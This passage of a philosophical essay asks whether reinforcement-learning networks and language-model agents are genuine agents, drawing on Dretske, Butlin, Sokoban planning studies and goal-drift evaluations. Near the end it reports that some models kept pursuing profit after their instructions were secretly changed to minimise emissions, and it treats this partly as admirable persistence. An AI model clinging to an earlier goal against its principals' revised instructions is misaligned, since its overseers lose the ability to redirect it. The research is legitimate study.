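- It learns this partly because the state goes along with that feature.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system in a certain state. At first this state has no special connection with pecking, but one forms because the pellets taste good. The connection would not have formed if the state had occurred with pebbles instead. Dretske held that once the connection has formed, the state has the function of indicating red pellets. Because it can fail in that function, for instance when a red bead triggers it, it is a representation.

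A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) explains how the thermostat differs from the bird using Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A drop in temperature is the triggering cause of the heating coming on. The structuring cause explains why the drop turns on the heating rather than the washing machine, which is that somebody wired the thermostat that way. The structuring cause of the bird's behavior is its own learning.

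Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing is not a product of learning. As Butlin notes, this is a strange conclusion, since Dretske had himself discussed networks that learn. Engineers can design a machine and let experience determine much of its wiring. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests that they could even build in states "destined" to acquire particular meanings later.

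Ludwig raises a more serious problem. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning only once it already controls the movement, so its meaning can't explain how the state came to control the movement. The state's earlier connection with red pellets explains that. This damages Dretske's claim that what a creature thinks explains what it does, but it doesn't affect the difference between the bird and the thermostat.

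Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Dretske's account, in which learning ties a state to one type of movement, fits the robot that stores action values, but it fits the more flexible, forward-searching robot badly. That robot's record that left leads to food makes it turn left on one day but not on the next.

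### Sorting pictures and playing games

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are also too permissive. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which it gave each category a probability for a picture, received the correct label and adjusted its settings to do better. A pattern of activity that correlated with pandas came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal.

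According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to the instrumental value of its outputs, their value as means to something later. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training only compares each answer with the right one. By contrast, a program in 2015 learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without being told which moves were correct. A move might earn no points but still be the only way to reach a place where points were available, and the program could learn this the same way the robot learned to open the door. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.

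If we remove the door, the robot makes one choice, collects its reward and starts again from the same place. Engineers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Butlin holds that systems built to solve only such problems are not generally agents, because their outputs don't change what they face next. These systems do lack an ability, since they could never learn to open a door when opening it brought no immediate reward. But the definition also implies that a creature learning which way to turn for food isn't acting unless the food is at least two steps away, which is hard to believe.

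Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough. Under the three-class scheme that Kagan and colleagues proposed in 2026, the system would no longer qualify as an agent, because its rule has stopped changing. Butlin still counts it as an agent, since its past learning explains what it does. Butlin's view seems right, because a man with severe amnesia may be unable to learn anything new, but he still acts when he makes tea.

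The emphasis on history also causes trouble when one system is derived from another. Suppose engineers record what a game-playing network trained by reward does in every state, then use supervised learning to train a second network to give the same outputs. Butlin denies that this mimic is an agent, because its own learning did not depend on the consequences of its outputs. If the engineers instead copied the first network's parameters onto another computer, the copy's outputs would result from learning by reward, so it would presumably qualify as an agent. But the mimic's outputs also result from that learning, indirectly, through the recordings. If the mimic developed the same inner workings as the copy, it would be hard to say why only the copy was an agent.

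### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, allows for several forms of agency. Systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and those that use a model to search forward can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

The maze example shows why this is appealing. The forward-searching robot goes right because right leads to water and water is now worth more than food. Those facts explain its choice and, given its goal, also count in favour of it. The other robot stores only the number 1.0 for going left. That number would be the same if left led to anything else worth 1.0, so it can't represent the fact that food is on the left. *Agency as a functional kind* proposes that modelling outcomes is the essence of agency, which would mean that this robot is not an agent.

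Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a model-free system can have intentions. They compare it to a person acting quickly and intuitively, and point out that much intentional human action is like this. They also cite a legal definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if he wants it, believes his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning, but it does require a belief that connects the act with that particular outcome, and an action value alone contains no such connection.

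### A network that learned to plan

We could tell which robot searches forward because we stipulated how each one works. The engineers who train a large network may not know whether it searches forward. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their version has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

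Bush and colleagues trained the network over 250 million moves. It received a reward of -0.01 for each step, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, and 10 when all four boxes were in place. They did not give it a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. They counted it as planning only if it formed possible courses of action, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

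They first used probes, simple classifiers designed to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes given the activity for a square and its neighbours scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for the four directions. Probes given the same patch of the board scored only 0.40 to 0.42. The network's activity therefore contained information about its future moves that was not readily visible in that part of the puzzle.

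When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions as arrows on the board, they formed routes. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and if one was blocked, the network replaced it with another. The network also did better with extra time to compute before moving. In some specially built levels, the obvious push onto a nearby target would block a corridor with another box at its far end. With corridors two squares long, the network solved at least half the levels without extra time. With corridors of 14 squares, it did so only if the experimenters made it stand still for three steps first, as we would expect if its search spread gradually along the corridor.

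A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the experimenters also changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes, where the network normally took the short one. Then they added the pattern for "never step here" to its activity along the short path, and the pattern for the first step of the long one. The network took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they altered, compared with 28% to 34% with random patterns of similar strength. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box along a longer route and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns.

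Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the connections inside a network of the same design. The network stores its planned routes in 59 of its 96 channels, which are something like separate maps of the board. The connections between these 59 channels encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of puzzles the network solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

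"Model-free", then, describes how engineers trained a network, not what the training produced. A system might act for reasons even if nobody gave it a model to reason with. The same point weakens the case against the mimic, since supervised learning might also produce a network that plans.

The Sokoban network is not quite like either robot in the maze. Like the forward-searching robot, it chooses a route by where the route leads. But its only input is the board, so it never receives the reward as information. If the engineers set the reward for boxes on targets to zero and did no more training, the network would go on pushing boxes onto targets. The rats that turned against their pellets could revise both their means and their end, but the network can revise only its means.

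### Whose goal is it?

Fulda and others hold that a machine's goals come from its designers, and that only a system with goals of its own is an agent. A network trained to play Sokoban pushes boxes onto targets because engineers chose to reward it for doing so. The question is whether that makes the goal the engineers' rather than the network's own.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that designers hand over control as a system learns. In one example, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a program has to block it by moving the same way. The program starts with no link between arrows and moves. It learns from reward which arrow goes with which move, and Räz thinks that it thereby comes to own the mechanism behind its behaviour. This is plausible for the means, which the designers didn't supply. But they still decided that blocking the attacker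 would count as success, so the objection still applies to the program's ends.

A better answer is that the engineers don't have the goal they set. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether a Sokoban-playing network could plan, and presumably did not care where the boxes ended up. A thermostat's owner does want a warm room, so the device serves the owner's goal. But nobody other than the Sokoban network has the goal that explains why it pushes the boxes. Parents can likewise bring up a child to love music without caring for it themselves, and the love is still the child's. The child may one day question that love, but a rat has goals of its own without being able to question them.

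Training can also produce a goal that the designers neither had themselves nor wanted the robot to have. Suppose a lamp was always next to the food during the robot's training. The robot might learn to head for the lamp, and if someone then moved the lamp, the robot would follow it and miss the food. Similarly, natural selection produced rats that will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no calories.

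If goals that come from outside a system don't count as its own, then animals don't have goals of their own either. Dennett argued that human beings are artefacts, which natural selection designed as survival machines for their genes. In Dennett (1994), *Postscript, 1994*, he was surprised that philosophers dismissed this as too radical, because he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

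Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, replies that Dennett relies on a disputed claim in biology, that natural selection explains our traits as a programmer's design explains a program. Elliott Sober has argued that selection only eliminates individuals. If a mouse inherits a useful trait from her mother, in whom it arose by mutation, then mutation and inheritance explain why she has it. The death of an uncle who lacked the trait is not part of the explanation. Karen Neander answers that selection does help to explain traits when it works cumulatively over many generations, and the dispute continues.

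Training is closer to an animal's own learning than to natural selection, because reward changes the very system whose behaviour we want to explain. But the comparison with animals doesn't depend on whether selection or mutation explains an animal's preferences. In either case, rats didn't choose to like sweet things, and they would have hardly any goals if a goal had to originate with its owner.

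Philosophers who tie goals to survival can accept all this. Selection gave the rat its appetite, but it did so by producing an animal that has to eat. If the engineers had reversed the rewards at the start, the network would have learned to push boxes off targets instead, and would have been no worse off. Poison would still harm a rat whose preferences had been reversed so that it sought poison. On this view, the reward measures success by the engineers' standard, and the network has no standard of its own.

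This reply is strong for the untrained network, since nothing about that network favours one outcome over the other. It is weaker for the trained network, because reversing the rewards now would change nothing unless training started again. The network would still look for a way round a wall to get a box to its target, and it would still have failed if the box ended up in a corner. Defenders can insist that this isn't real failure because the network loses nothing by it. But the soldier who threw himself on the grenade had a goal that his survival didn't depend on, and the imaginary rat that no longer needed food was still after the cheese. The reply does show that the network has no needs, which matters to whether switching it off would be bad for it, but much less to what it is trying to do.

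## Whether systems built on language models are agents

Unlike a network that plays Sokoban, a system built on a language model can describe what it is doing. Suppose a woman asks such a system to book her a train from London to Edinburgh for under £60. It writes that it will compare fares, picks a cheap train and, when that train turns out to be full, books a later one. This looks like the pursuit of a goal, and the system describes it as one. It might well give that description even if it had no goals, because it learned to write from texts by people who had them.

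### Which thing is the candidate?

The booking system is built around a trained network, a large set of numbers that turns a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code around the network the "harness". The harness also keeps track of the task, sends commands to tools such as a ticket seller's website, and adds the results to the text. When we ask whether "it" is an agent, "it" could therefore refer to at least four things.

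| Candidate | What it consists of | Can it change course when the train is full? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Fixed numbers that turn a text into probabilities | Not by itself, since it produces only one set of probabilities at a time |
| The character | The helpful assistant whom the text portrays | Only if the portrayal affects what the system writes |
| One running conversation | The network applied again and again to a growing text | Only if somebody tells it that the train is full |
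| The whole loop | The network, the text, the memory, the tools and the harness | Yes, because the ticket seller's reply goes into the text and can change the next command |

The network is probably not what wants the ticket. It may be helping a buyer bargain down the price of a car in one conversation while helping the seller keep the price up in another. If the network were the agent, it would have both goals at once.

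The character is no better a candidate for the agent. If a user asks for a dialogue between a buyer and a seller, the text will portray two people with opposite aims, neither of whom exists. The assistant in the booking conversation differs from them in that its portrayal can affect what the system does. If the text portrays it as careful, the system is more likely to write a command that checks the fare, which the harness will carry out. The portrayal helps to explain what the loop does, but the loop is still what checks the fare.

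The loop is the best candidate, because only the loop can act on the ticket seller's website and respond to the result. List similarly thinks that free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require an agent's goals and actions to depend partly on what it has learned and done as an individual. They judged that the language models of the time were not agents, but that a suitable combination of a model with memory and tools might be one.

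### What training and tools contribute

Language models are first trained to predict text. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes an untrained network that receives "Elephants don't play" and assigns the highest probability to "purple". The training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the actual next word, "chess", and slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. The network's prediction has no effect on the text it receives next, because the procedure always continues with the real text. At this stage the network resembles AlexNet, the image classifier, and fails Butlin's test for agency, which requires learning that is sensitive to what an output leads to later.

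A network trained to predict text may do more than predict text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that prediction is all it does, because this inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of the system. Natural selection shaped hawks by their success in reproducing, but a hawk that dives at a mouse isn't reproducing. Similarly, a network that has to predict how a story about a sensible traveller continues may do better if it can work out how she could get to Edinburgh.

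Developers then train the network by reward. They have people rate its answers and adjust it to produce answers that get higher ratings. They also let it write long chains of reasoning and reward the better ones. The network's output becomes its next input, so training can make a line of reasoning more likely because of the answer it leads to, even if the line solves nothing by itself. The robot in the maze learned in the same way to open a door that earned it no reward by itself. Millière and Buckner think many language-model agents arguably pass Butlin's test, particularly those trained on people's preferences or equipped with memory.

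The tools add feedback from outside the conversation. The network's weights usually stay the same during a task, but the record of the task grows, so the same reply from the ticket seller can lead to a different command later. Kagan and colleagues, who think that only systems with changing rules can be agents, would have to decide whether a note the system wrote for itself is part of its rule or just another input.

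If we judge a system's goal by what it would do in different circumstances, the booking system's goal is to get the ticket. When the train fills up, it looks for another train rather than a more predictable sentence. This counts against Dung's suggestion, reported by Millière and Buckner, that language models pursue accurate prediction or reward, as does the fact that a network receives no reward once it has finished training.

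### Nothing at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009: individuality, normativity and asymmetry. They conclude that language models fail the first two and partly fail the third.

A language model fails the individuality condition because its activity doesn't produce or maintain it. People supply the power and repair the machines, and a conversation doesn't change the network. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the hardware works the same way whatever it computes. The model fails the normativity condition because nothing is at stake for it. Engineers chose the error that training reduces, and answering badly doesn't destroy the model.

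A language model partly meets the asymmetry condition. It needs a prompt to start, but each word it writes changes what it responds to next, and memory and tools give it more influence over the exchange. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to something that rolls downhill but can partly reshape the slope.

The loop is a better candidate on asymmetry but not on individuality, because the booking system doesn't make its own parts either. If agents must maintain themselves, the booking system isn't an agent. But the imaginary rat that no longer needed food gave us a reason to doubt that requirement. Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that philosophers who define the mind by information processing could comfortably count language models as agents.

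Barandiaran and Almendros also argue, without relying on self-maintenance, that a language model can often find its own mistakes when asked to look but never detects them unprompted, whereas a lioness doesn't need to be told that the zebra got away. This is a reasonable criticism of a model that answers a single question, but in the booking system the ticket seller's reply takes the place of the user's prompt. They could respond that a full train is a failure only by the passenger's standard.

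One suggestion is to think of a language model as a "library-that-talks". This description suits a model that answers questions about the history of Edinburgh. It fits less well when the model runs in a loop as part of a system that can take actions, such as buying train tickets.

### Is there one thing that lasts?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents do not easily satisfy any account of agency, because it is unclear whether any one lasting thing is the agent. They attribute this to four features of the underlying network. It keeps no record from one use to the next, and its output depends partly on chance. A small change in wording can greatly alter its answer. It also deals with the world only through text, so a misleading description can change what it treats as real.

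We can test whether a system built on a language model is an agent by building it up piece by piece. In a single question and answer, nothing distinguishes an agent from the network, the prompt or the text. Adding the earlier conversation makes the answers more coherent, but anyone who shortens or edits the record can change what the system seems committed to. A memory store only gives the network more to read, and two systems may share one store. Tools leave a log of what the system did, but the same words may produce a different command next time.

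Perrier and Bennett are right about the case of a single question and answer. The later steps of their argument are less convincing, because the loop keeps a record even though the network doesn't, and that record affects what the loop does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such systems to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. He still acts, even though other people can mislead him by changing what he reads.

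Randomness in the system's choices is not a serious problem for its agency either. If the woman makes the same request twice, the system may book different trains. This is some reason to deny that one agent persists through both runs, but each run may still have been pursuing a ticket, just as two clerks can try equally hard to help her and choose different trains. A run that kept losing track of the ticket would be better evidence against agency. Perrier and Bennett agree that how much these features undermine agency is largely an empirical question, and recommend measuring it.

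### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that drawing a word at random isn't making a choice. Suppose that, for a train's departure time, the network gives "9:00" a probability of 0.7 and "10:00" a probability of 0.3. If the draw produces "10:00", that doesn't mean the system chose the later train.

The booking system would still work if the harness always took the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Whether the system chooses a train depends on where the probabilities come from. If "9:00" gets a probability of 0.7 because that train is cheaper, and would have got a lower one if the fare had been higher, the system is responding to something that counts in favour of the train.

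Keshet denies that this amounts to responding to reasons. He thinks the probabilities reflect statistical patterns in language, and that a model that reasons in writing before it answers only produces more text from the same patterns. In support, he says that training uses real text and never the model's own samples. That is true of the first stage of training but not of training by reward, in which the network produces its own answers and training adjusts the network according to how well they succeed.

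His main conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires commitments. Someone who makes a promise considers herself bound by it and can recognise that she has broken it. A language model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking one in another, without treating either statement as binding. This may show that we shouldn't blame the booking system for buying the wrong ticket. But like Himma's argument about moral agency, it doesn't rule out simpler kinds of agency.

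Keshet also argues that a model's words have meaning only for us, like the "22°C" on a thermometer. This objection would be more damaging, because a system whose states are about nothing can't represent a goal. Millière and Buckner describe a reply by Mollo and Millière, who argue that training on people's ratings can favour internal states because they help the model to be accurate about the world. Those states could then have the function of representing the world, as a state in Dretske's bird came to represent red pellets.

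*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It considers Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them through a mapping between its internal states and the world. The review objects that this wouldn't show that the model performs the mapping intentionally. But a rat doesn't intend its internal states to stand for cheese, so basic agency shouldn't require an intentional mapping.

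### List's conditions applied

Martela (2025) makes the most ambitious argument in favour in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, claiming that some language-model agents even have "functional free will". He means systems with memory and planning that set themselves goals, break them into steps and change tactics in response to what happens. He applies List's three conditions: acting on a goal, having real alternatives and controlling what one does. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he finds all three in both systems he examines. One, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. The other is an imaginary drone, so it can only illustrate the conditions and isn't evidence that any existing system meets them.

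List is more cautious and doesn't try to settle whether any current system qualifies. He also avoids the phrase "functional free will", because it may suggest a lesser kind of freedom.

His framework answers the objection that a language model is only a mechanism, since people consist of mechanisms too. He also replies to critics who say that language models merely produce statistically likely words. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs could help a system predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence for this in the internal activity of language models, which encoded where places are and when events happened. Rewording the prompt made little difference. If a model's representation of the world is this stable, the model depends less on wording than Perrier and Bennett suggest.

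These replies don't address self-maintenance, since a system could satisfy all of List's conditions and still have nothing at stake. They also don't show that every use of a language model involves a goal. We may be able to explain why a chatbot names the capital of Scotland without mentioning a goal. The booking system's goal explains more, including why it would have kept the first train if there had been a seat. We can test whether a goal controls what such a system does by changing its instructions and circumstances and observing how it responds.

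### Keys, doors and rotated grids

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability to achieve it. A system that fails to find the cheapest train may be unable to compare fares, or it may be able to but stop after checking two. They measured how fully models used their abilities on tasks that required combining several. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. Developers have since replaced those models, but the distinction is still useful.

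In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. It had to reach a goal square on a grid, one step at a time, with the whole grid shown to it as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. But when they reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant change in how well the model did. We would expect this of a system that finds its way to the goal, but not of one that favours certain directions or layouts.

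In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It nevertheless reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

The model can take a detour that its goal requires, but something else also influences its behaviour. It may have learned from its training texts that keys in stories and games are usually worth having. Even so, the model was still heading for the goal, just as people distracted by green diamonds are still searching for the red circle.

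Arghal and colleagues also found that they could read a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, and that the model's moves broadly fitted this map. This is weaker evidence than researchers obtained from the Sokoban network, where they changed the network's plans and observed the effect.

### Holding to a goal under pressure

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether models keep to a goal when other considerations pull them away from it. Each model managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to reduce emissions instead. The stocks that served one aim never served the other. The experimenters measured drift as

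drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*G* − *M*) / *T*,

where *G* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that don't, and *T* is the total. With 80 of every 100 dollars in the right stocks and 20 in the wrong ones, drift is 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted over 30 steps. The others, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed very little or no drift. This is good evidence of persistence, at least for a task of this length.

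The experimenters then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

How we interpret this depends on whether the candidate for agency is the network or the loop. The new network hadn't abandoned a goal, because it had only just been installed. The loop was already drifting before its network was replaced, and sometimes continued to drift afterwards. Part of what steers such a system is therefore in its record, as Perrier and Bennett feared. But a new manager who finds a file full of low-emission investments might also think that her firm wanted them. When the experimenters stated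 more explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal, GPT-5-mini's results went from imperfect to consistently good, so it may have misunderstood the goal rather than lost it.

In a further test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. Then, without announcing the change, the experimenters rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before responding. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

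Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the models departed from their current instructions. But these two models kept pursuing their earlier goal, as we would expect of a person whose orders somebody had secretly altered. The test measures obedience as much as persistence. It also gives some support to List's condition of control, since changing the goal in the instructions changed what most of the models did.

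Much longer tasks give mixed results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which models managed a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a useless loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model's memory filling up. In other systems, the harness can cause drift when it compresses a long record to save space, which may silently erase part of the record.

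We can't infer the limits of today's systems from these failures. The newest models that Menon and colleagues tested came out in late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Menon and colleagues cite a finding that the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A system that breaks down may also have had a goal beforehand, just as a person who panics and forgets why she came to the station had been trying to catch a train.

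### Goals on request

Chai and Railton observe that people set most of the end goals of today's AI agents, which are free to choose only plans and sub-goals. For the Sokoban network, we could reply that nobody else wanted the boxes on their targets, but we can't say that here because the passenger does want to go to Edinburgh.

A human clerk who books a ticket gets her goal from the passenger, as a booking system built on a language model does, but finding a seat is still her goal while she looks for one. Unlike the system, she has other goals that explain why she helps, such as keeping her job. The system has only a trained tendency to adopt the goals users give it. As Millière and Buckner explain, Butlin thinks that an agent has desires only if it has acquired an integrated set of goals through learning and uses them in practical reasoning. By that standard, most language-model agents pursue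 goals without having desires.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, behave when they can choose their own goals. People explored gradually, and their approaches varied. Most models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly. Separate copies of the same model behaved much alike.

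Sticking to one solution doesn't count against having a goal, since many animals do the same. The similarity between copies is more revealing, because it suggests that a system's choices come from the training all its copies share rather than from its individual history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would therefore hesitate to call the choices its own. A system that kept its memories over months of work might develop different goals from those of its copies. Researchers could test this by giving several copies different histories and then offering them all the same free choice.
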